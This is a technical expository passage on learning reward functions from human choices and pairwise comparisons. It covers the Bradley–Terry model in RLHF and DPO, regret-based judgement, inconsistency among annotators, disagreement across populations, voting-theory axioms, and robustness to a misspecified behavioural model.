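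Interventions can identify some biases that depend on what a person already believes. Suppose the system makes a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will learn to avoid it, but someone with strong confirmation bias will dismiss the failures and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the person starts out confident enough in the option, a long enough run of failures will distinguish the two cases with any desired reliability. The same test cannot detect someone who misses half of her successes, because a run of failures contains no successes.

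The proof also assumes that the system is choosing between two fully specified kinds of person, both of whom care only about success. A real person might keep choosing a failing option because she enjoys it, and the test would wrongly classify her as biased.

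## Learning rewards from human comparisons of trajectories and AI responses

AI developers can learn what people want more directly than by only watching them, by showing someone two results and asking which is better. But the answer is still a choice, so developers need a behavioural model to infer a reward from it.

### How developers collect and fit comparisons

Developers of language models usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, developers also train the language model to imitate good answers before they collect comparisons, and in the final training they penalise it for moving too far from that starting point.

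Interfaces for collecting the comparisons vary. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, shows an early one from Anthropic, which used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, and one from Chatbot Arena, a public site for ranking chatbots, which let people declare a tie. In practice, almost all developers reduce each comparison to a chosen response and a rejected one. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model by looking for the reward function r that makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

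−ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

Robotics researchers instead show people pairs of trajectories (records of how a robot moved). In one task from Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a simulated robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the person, and a trajectory's reward is the total over its moments. The researchers estimate the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, and an algorithm picks each new pair to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

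### What unlimited comparisons would identify

For language models, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best-fitting reward equals the true score plus a constant. The proof assumes that people follow Luce's rule and that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. It leaves out prompts for simplicity. When prompts are included, each has its own constant, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a request for a goldfish poem would not change any prediction, so the data cannot show whether a model's poems are better than its medical advice.

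The missing constants don't affect the usual training. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the model before this training and β is the strength of the penalty. A constant for the prompt multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, which cancels. But the constants would matter to a developer who blocked all answers that score below zero. The size of the gaps between scores also matters, because doubling every gap has the same effect on training as halving β. As with any Bradley–Terry scores, that size depends on how reliable the developer assumes people are.

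Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of trajectory comparison leave undetermined about the reward. The results in the first two rows of the table assume Bradley–Terry noise of a known size, and those in the other two assume people never make mistakes.

| What people compare | Noise | What unlimited answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Bradley–Terry | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
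| Complete trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, and the rewards for unreachable steps |
| Fragments of any length | None | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments any change that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero |
| Gambles over complete trajectories | None | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, the rewards for unreachable steps, and the scale |

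Comparisons of trajectory fragments can reveal more about a person's preferences than ordinary behaviour does. The walker's choices at the junction could not show whether she liked the left path or the beach it led to, and neither could comparisons of complete walks. If she also compared the left path alone with the right path alone, her answers would distinguish the two explanations.

As with ordinary behaviour, how often people make mistakes reveals how much better one option is than another. However, Skalse and colleagues stress that the results for noisy comparisons depend on the precise form of the noise and on knowing the exact probability of each choice for every pair. Language-model developers often collect only one judgement per pair, so the reward model has to estimate these probabilities by generalising from other prompts.

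### Judging decisions instead of rewards

These results for trajectories also assume that people judge a segment by the total reward in it, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call its partial return. They propose that people instead judge how far the segment departs from the best available decisions. Without chance events, this departure, or regret, is

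regret = V\*(start) − (reward in the segment + V\*(end))

where V\* is the most reward anyone could collect from a state onwards. Suppose a delivery van is three steps from its destination and every step costs 1. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. But the regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 for the first segment and −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4 for the second. If the probability of a preference is the logistic function of the difference in regret, people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

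When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure each action by its expected long-run value, so a good decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly. The two models make the same predictions about two answers to a single prompt if the interaction ends after the answer, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them.

If people judge by regret, a developer who fits the usual model can still get a perfect fit by setting each action's reward to minus its regret. For the walker, that means −2 for the right path and 0 for the left path, the beach and the car park. Like the reward built from logarithms, this reward favours the worse path once the council reroutes the paths.

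The usual model can also fail when people really do judge by return. Knox and colleagues give several counterexamples:

- A safe action pays nothing, and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, and the safe one if it is 9. People who judge returns without error rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing in both cases.
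- An adapted version of their second example has no chance events. A robot can leave a room in one step that costs 10 or in two steps that cost 4 each. Two steps are better, but they would be worse if they cost 6 each. People who compare single steps without error prefer either cheap step to the expensive one in both cases.
- If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison, even with noise. But a van that loses 1 per step heads for its destination, while a van that gains 1 per step never wants to arrive.
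- If each segment is a single step, the comparisons do not reveal the discount factor.

The third counterexample is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy fragments, because they allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, and those comparisons determine the constant.

Knox and colleagues then prove that regret-based judgements identify the optimal policies. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. A reward that fits unlimited data perfectly must rank all segments as the true reward does, so it ranks the same segments highest. Together, those segments contain every optimal action in every state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only such actions. The proof holds without noise, and with any noise that still makes people prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time.

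However, the theorem does not guarantee that a developer will recover the true reward. The walker's true reward and the false one above give every action the same regret, so even a developer who fits the regret model cannot tell them apart. The developer would learn the best route through the present paths, but not necessarily through new ones.

To test the two models on people, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a virtual van around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs and bonuses along the way. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to giving people's actual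 answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Neither model predicted individual answers well, partly because neither allows for the "no preference" answers that people sometimes gave.

The fitted rewards differed less when there was plenty of data. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 18 to 90. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the return model's results. Without that batch, the return model did worse than driving at random.

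This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward in a segment. But the participants had learned the rewards and practised driving, so they could often recognise a bad decision. People who judge an unfamiliar task may not know what the best decision was. The grid also had no chance events, so the experiment did not test whether people excuse bad luck.

### When evaluators miss part of what happened

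Both models assume that the evaluator sees the whole segment. Suppose a software agent reports that it has installed a program, and the evaluator cannot check. She values a true report at 3 and a false one at −1, and thinks they are equally likely, so the report's average value to her is 1. Her comparisons would be the same if she valued true and false reports at 1 each. We therefore cannot tell from the data that she minds being misled, and training on them does not reward the agent for installing the program.

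Showing the evaluator more evidence can help the analyst infer her values if he knows how it changes her beliefs. Suppose a log file raises her probability that the report is true from 50% to 90%, and the report's average value to her rises from 1 to 2.6. Dividing the increase of 1.6 by the change in probability, 0.4, gives the correct difference of 4 between the value of a true report and a false one. But if the analyst thinks the log raised her probability only to 70%, he will infer a difference of 8, however many comparisons he collects.

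Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related case in which the AI system has the partial view. A chatbot, for example, receives a user's words but not her beliefs or goals. Their method estimates the hidden state from a learned model, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to those estimates. They prove that, under conditions that stop errors from building up over time, one part of the reward error shrinks as people make more comparisons. More comparisons do not remove the part caused by mistakes in the model of hidden states. They also describe work by Kausik and colleagues in which the surroundings are visible but people's feedback depends on a hidden internal state.

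Evaluators may also overlook something they can see. In the model that Merker and colleagues use, each feature's effect on a judgement is its weight in the reward multiplied by the attention the person pays to it, and comparisons identify only that product. If an evaluator doesn't notice how close the cup comes to a person, an analyst who assumes full attention will conclude that the evaluator doesn't care about the distance. Merker and colleagues had the robot tell people which features to focus on, and in a user study this significantly improved the inferred rewards. Their model assumes that people then ignore every other feature, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

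### How consistently people judge AI responses

The most direct evidence on consistency comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one response much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

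If their preferences had not changed and their errors were independent, Birnbaum's formula would imply an error rate of about 20%, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This calculation counts a switch to "about the same" as a reversal, so the true rate could be lower. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will be more consistent when one response is much better. But with so few repeats, the gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance.

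Ratings of single items are also unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). However, the PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

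Agreement between different people varies with the task:

- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time.
- *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.
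- Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between AI responses. They matched the existing labels 56% of the time. The dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time.

If everyone had the same preferences and made errors 20% of the time, two people would agree on 68% of comparisons. Lower agreement could mean that people want different things or that the pairs were harder to judge. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how often people agree with themselves and with others on the same pairs. The difference matters because, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out, pooled answers can be intransitive even if each person's answers are transitive.

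Wu also tested whether people notice when their answer has been changed. After some choices, Wu asked participants to explain their decision but showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that explanations are a poor check on whether a recorded preference is right. But it doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw the pair again, because they did not see the two responses side by side when explaining their choice.

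### Length, confidence and order

Suppose people give answers a fixed bonus per word because length looks like effort. Their choices will fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores that include the bonus. People who want longer answers would make the same choices, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the bonus is a bias.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may prefer longer responses because they seem more helpful, and may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong, but it does not measure either effect. A correlation between length and a reward model's scores would not show that annotators prefer longer responses, because the reward model can introduce one. When Wu swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs, which removes all information about people's preferences, the correlation between length and score rose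 from 0.16 to 0.39.

The effect of order is easier to identify, because position is not part of what people value in a response. Suppose people choose a response 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. The response is better by their average, 0.90, and being on the left adds half their difference, 0.49. Developers can make this correction if they randomise the order and record it.

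Order can strongly affect people's choices. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. For AI responses, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people gave stable ratings of how alike two responses were when they saw the pair again in reverse order. This suggests that the raters were paying attention, but order could still affect which response people prefer.

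### The missing tests for cycles

No one seems to have published measurements of how often one person's preferences between AI responses form a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles but give no rate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers often assume transitivity instead of measuring it. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which people often violate when some pairs are easier to compare than others.

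*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often language models' judgments of long answers to questions form cycles: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are a poor guide to people's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given the user's personal information predicted only 60% of the user's clear preferences.

Even for people, a raw rate of cycles would not be enough to reject the Bradley–Terry model. If someone chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the model predicts that she will choose A over C 94% of the time. It also predicts that if she judges each pair once, her three answers will form a cycle 7.5% of the time. By the product rule, the model fails only if one direction of the cycle is more common than the other.

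To test this, researchers would need the same people to compare all three pairs of responses to a prompt many times. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, a hundred comparisons of each pair were enough to detect the failure. That is 300 judgements of three responses, and a developer training a reward model would usually rather spread them over 300 prompts.

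## What fitted scores mean when the model is wrong or people disagree

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model without knowing whether it holds. If it is wrong, more data still make the scores more precise, but what the scores measure depends on how the fitting method resolves conflicts in the data, including conflicts between people who want different things.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

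Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. In 1982 the economist Halbert White worked out what this method converges to when no version of the model is true. Under some technical conditions, the estimates approach the version of the model that is closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single pair, if people choose the first option with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

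p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is zero when q equals p, and it grows as they move apart.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for comparisons. Apart from a constant, the usual loss is proportional to the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. A pair that makes up 10% of the comparisons therefore counts ten times as much as one that makes up 1%, and a pair that nobody compares doesn't count.

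They checked this with two sets of simulated comparisons. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other violated it without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same values in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was false. Much of the 6.6-point error comes from the model itself, so more data would not remove that part.

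Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for a perfect fit. There must be a positive number h(y) for each response y such that, for every pair in the data, the ratio of records choosing y over y′ to records choosing y′ over y equals h(y) / h(y′). This extends the multiplication condition on odds to data with missing pairs.

A developer can guarantee a perfect fit without anyone judging the answers, by drawing the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another, independently for each prompt. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times as often the first source produces it as the second. For example, if the developer labels a strong model's answers "chosen" and a weak model's answers "rejected", an answer that the strong model gives 20% of the time and the weak model gives 10% of the time has a score of ln 2, or about 0.7.

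Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence as a diagnostic. Independence fails, for example, when developers create the chosen response by editing the rejected one. But a failure is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because people's judgements can follow the model exactly and still break independence. One reason is that nobody compares a response with itself. The product rule is a more direct test when the data cover closed chains of pairs.

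### Average win rates and the Borda count

Suppose people compare every pair equally often. At the best-fitting scores, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For option a, this gives

Σ σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over every other option b. The left-hand side is how many wins the model predicts for a if it meets each rival once, and the right-hand side is how many it really gets on average. The fitted model therefore gets every option's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong.

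If a has a higher score than c, the model predicts that a does better than c against every third option and beats c more than half the time. So a has a higher predicted average win rate than c. Because the predicted and actual averages are equal, the scores rank the options by their actual average win rates.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* and connect it to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. They note that Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar results in 2014 but did not consider differences between people that the data leave out.

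The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, the other 45% rank B over C over A, and nobody makes mistakes. The average win rates are 0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C. If we fix A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | True share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
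| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. Someone could defend this ranking, because everyone puts B first or second while 45% of people put A last. But the model's prediction that 63% of people prefer B to A is false, and unlimited data would not correct it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.5. A, their favorite, would then come first.

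### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

If the data contained only comparisons of A with B, A would score 0.2 higher than B. If it contains all three pairs in equal numbers, B scores higher. A ranks first again once people compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The developer can therefore change the ranking by changing how often people are asked about each pair, even if nobody's preferences change.

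Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which a small change is enough. Two equally common types of user follow the Bradley–Terry model with different rewards:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When responses 1 and 2 are sampled equally often for comparison, the fitted scores rank response 2 first if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and response 1 first if it makes up 4%. Developers often sample the responses from a language model, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on how often that model produces a third.

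Shirali and colleagues also applied the idea to a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers, which ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as options and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers. The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared gave a different Borda winner. The example uses real opinions but simulated pairwise comparisons.

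### Disagreement that pairs cannot reveal

The preferences for A, B and C at least violate the product rule, so an analyst could tell something was wrong. Other kinds of disagreement can't be detected from pairwise data. A population split evenly between the rankings xyz and zyx gives 50–50 on every pair, just like one person who alternates between them. So does a population in which all six rankings are equally common. The Bradley–Terry model fits both populations perfectly, with equal scores for all three options. Asking people to pick their favourite of the three would distinguish the populations, because a third of the second would pick y and nobody in the first would.

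*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves a similar result for people who make mistakes. In its model, a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the weights vary from person to person. Suppose length is the only feature, half the population gives it a weight of β, and the other half gives it −β. Choices between any two responses then split 50–50 whatever β is, so even one comparison from each of infinitely many people could not show whether they feel strongly about length or don't care.

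Choices from three responses would show it. If the responses are one, two and three pages long, the middle one gets 33% of choices when β is 0, 24% when β is 1 and 12% when β is 2. More generally, a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate, implies that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that the features vary enough and that each person follows Luce's rule with weighted-sum scores. Without these assumptions, even choices from every possible menu can leave a mixture of rankings undetermined, as Fishburn showed with a four-option example.

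Annotators' instructions can also conflict. HH-RLHF combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the standard used for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and it detected the conflict between the two standards.

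However, an even split on a single pair has at least three possible explanations. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show which kinds of question can tell them apart.

| What is really happening | One forced choice per person | Same person asked twice | "No preference" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that varies at random | 50–50 | Changes answer half the time | Nobody uses it |
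| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50–50 | Never changes answer | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | Changes answer half the time | Everybody uses it |

To measure lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and take each person's average answer over many repetitions. The variance of these averages between people, τ, is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and can reach 1 if each person always gives the same answer. They prove that

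(how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with herself) = τ / 2

If two people disagree on 45% of occasions and one person contradicts herself on 30%, τ is 0.3. This calculation is valid only if both rates come from the same questions. The proof also assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given her lasting tendencies, and that people with no preference choose each option with equal probability. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm preference.

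The explanation matters because different explanations call for different responses. A developer might average out noise, offer different answers to people who disagree, and ask a better question if people have no preference. Simulations used 512 single judgements per question, up to 64 repeated pairs, and up to 64 answers with "no preference" allowed. Only the combination of all three kinds of data reliably identified the right response. Developers who collect one judgement per pair would have to pool similar questions and assume that people disagree about them in the same way.

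### Tests from social choice theory

Once people disagree, a reward model works like a voting system, and social choice theorists have long judged voting systems by axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to fitted rewards:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the fitted scores must produce it.

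Ge and colleagues study reward models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features, and assume that each person's ranking also comes from such a sum. They prove that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both axioms, even when every pair is compared the same number of times.

A simplified version of their counterexample uses four responses with two features, detail and warmth. Suppose 60% of people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 20. The other 40% dislike detail and ignore warmth, so their weights are −1 and 0. Everyone ranks the responses without error, and the data contain every pair equally often. The best-fitting weights are about 0.19 for detail and 0.12 for warmth.

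| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 23 | −3 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 22 | −2 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.193 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.01 | −0.99 | 0.191 |

Everyone prefers D to C, the majority because it is slightly warmer and the minority because it is slightly less detailed. The fitted model scores D below C because its weights are a compromise between the two groups that reflects neither group's reason for preferring D. The ranking A, B, D, C agrees with the majority on every pair, so the fitted scores violate both axioms.

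The theorem doesn't establish how often such violations occur. In this example, C and D are almost identical, so ranking them in the wrong order would do little harm. The failure of Pareto optimality also depends on restricting scores to weighted sums. If each response can have any score, and the data contain complete rankings with every pair equally common, a response that everyone prefers to another must have a higher average win rate. The restriction is realistic when developers keep a language model's internal features fixed and train only a final layer of weights, but less so when they train the whole network.

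Majority consistency fails more broadly, including in the example with A, B and C, where every option could have any score. Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both axioms. They also prove that no rule for weighted-sum rewards can satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's choice in each pair.

### When each pair has only one label

If reward modelling violates such basic axioms, its practical success needs explaining. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that one of the two axioms, pairwise majority consistency, holds under the conditions in which developers usually collect data. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs. Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted scores satisfy the axiom and that a response that beats each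 of the others in a majority vote always gets the highest score, but they also show that Pareto optimality can still fail.

This follows from the link to the Borda count. With one label per pair, a response's average win rate is the share of its rivals that it beat. A response that beat them all has a rate of 1, so it ranks first.

But "majority" here means the one person who answered, who may not agree with most of the population. Suppose a different person, drawn at random from the 55% and the 45%, judges each pair of A, B and C. Everyone prefers B to C, so there are three possible results:

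- A beats both B and C, with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. A comes first.
- B beats A, with probability 45%. B comes first.
- A beats B but loses to C, with probability 0.55 × 0.45, or about 25%. The labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. This violates Pareto optimality, because everyone prefers B to C.

The result about majorities holds in all three cases, but the option that most people prefer to each alternative comes first only 30% of the time. If one person judged all three pairs, A would come first 55% of the time.

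The assumption about labelling is fairly realistic for a single prompt. Many datasets contain only two responses per prompt, and Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having a labeller rank four to nine responses. But a reward model also generalises across prompts. If different people judge similar responses to similar prompts, the model has to fit all their answers together, much as if several people had judged the same pair. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies to each prompt's responses in isolation.

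Single labels also make the sizes of the scores hard to interpret. If the labels form a consistent ranking, wider gaps between scores always fit better, so no finite scores are best. The fitted gaps then depend on when training stops, or on any penalty for large scores, and don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour under single labels "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring more labellers. For data with several labels per pair, they propose replacing each pair's labels with one majority verdict before fitting. The scores then rank responses by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). In the example, this rule would put A first, and it would treat the 55% majority for A over B the same as the unanimous preference for B over C.

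### What direct alignment can recover

Some developers skip the reward model. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to the score

β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the new model, and π_ref and β are the starting model and the penalty strength, as before. This is the earlier formula for the best policy, solved for the reward. Shirali and colleagues show that, in a mixed population, these scores follow the Borda count too, so DPO has the same sensitivity to which responses people compare.

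They argue that a single model for everyone should instead maximise the average reward across types of user. Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, so it shouldn't change the overall ranking either. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards keep the ranking unchanged, and the average gives every user the same weight.

The average would give strong preferences more weight than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving them out helps most users slightly but could seriously harm the students who need the money. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same problem, in which standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

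Anonymous comparisons cannot identify the ranking by average reward. Suppose people choose x over y 55% of the time. If everyone is alike, the average score gap is 0.20 in favour of x. But if 60% of people choose x 90% of the time and the other 40% choose it only 2.5% of the time, the overall share is still 55%, yet the average gap is 0.15 in favour of y. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for two options and two types of people who make no mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any noise that makes choice probabilities change continuously with the rewards.

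A second comparison from each person helps. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate V, the variance of the score gap between users, and then approximate the overall share choosing x as

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

where m is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the mixed population above, m is −0.15 and V is about 8.2. The usual formula, σ(m), would predict that 46% of choices go to x. The corrected one predicts 54%, close to the true 55%. The correction is only an approximation, so it doesn't guarantee the right policy even with unlimited data.

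If every type of user judges every pair, a direct method can recover the best policy exactly. Suppose two equally common types choose x over y 90% and 5% of the time. Both choose x in 4.5% of cases and both choose y in 9.5%. The ratio of these figures is the product of the two types' odds of choosing x, so its logarithm is the sum of their score gaps. Half of that sum is the average gap. But this method uses only the 14% of cases in which the types agree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types, any direct loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every case in which the types disagree.

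Developers can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the data with the average. When they don't know the types, they can try to infer them. Chidambaram and colleagues group annotators whose answers follow similar patterns and train one language model per group. They then combine the models to minimize the largest loss that any group suffers from sharing a single model.

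All these methods measure the strength of a preference by how reliably people act on it. In the mixed population, the 40% outweigh the 60% because they choose y 97.5% of the time, while the 60% choose x only 90% of the time. If the 40% are just more careful annotators, they get extra influence in the average even if they want y no more strongly than the others want x.

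## How errors in the behavioural model change an inferred reward

An analyst who infers rewards from behaviour over time will always get the behavioural model slightly wrong, because no simple rule describes people exactly. He can misjudge how noisy a person's choices are and still learn exactly what would be best for her. But if he gets her discount factor wrong by 0.01, a reward that fits her behaviour perfectly may favour the option she likes less.

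### Two standards for an acceptable reward

Skalse and Abate define robustness to such errors. Let f be the behavioural model that the analyst assumes, and g the one that really produces the person's behaviour. Each turns a reward into a policy. If her true reward is R\*, an analyst with unlimited data sees the policy g(R\*). He then settles on some reward R_H that explains this policy under his own model, so that

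f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R_H is acceptable, whatever R\* is. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f leads to an acceptable reward when it is the true model.

A weaker standard for "acceptable" requires R_H and R\* to have the same best policies, which is enough for an AI system that can find and carry out the best policy. A stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the system has to choose between imperfect ones.

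Skalse and Abate prove a simple test for both standards. If f leads to an acceptable reward when it is true, then f is robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some change that always turns a reward into an equivalent one. The person must therefore behave just as the analyst's model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

### What the softmax model tolerates

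Skalse and Abate use the term Boltzmann rationality for the version of the softmax rule in which a person chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ\*(s, a)). Q\* is the action's long-run value if the person acts perfectly afterwards, and a higher β means less noisy choices.

Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The first two changes have no effect on softmax behaviour, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. By the test above, an error in β is therefore the only error under which the softmax model preserves the full ranking. For example, the walker who takes the left path 88% of the time values it at 2 more than the right path if β is 1, and at 1 more if β is 2, so she prefers the left path in both cases.

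The true β can depend on what the person wants, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose a hiker passes two junctions. A wrong turn lowers her reward by 2 at the first and by 3 at the second. She is alert at the first (β = 1) and tired at the second (β = 0.5), so she turns correctly 88% and 82% of the time. An analyst who assumes that β is always 1 will infer losses of 2 and 1.5. He will know the right turn at both junctions, but if he can put up only one signpost, he will put it at the first, where a wrong turn lowers her reward less.

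The hiker's case meets the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model recovers the best policies if and only if the person has some chance of taking every action and is always most likely to take an optimal one. This condition covers many kinds of behaviour, such as taking the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picking at random.

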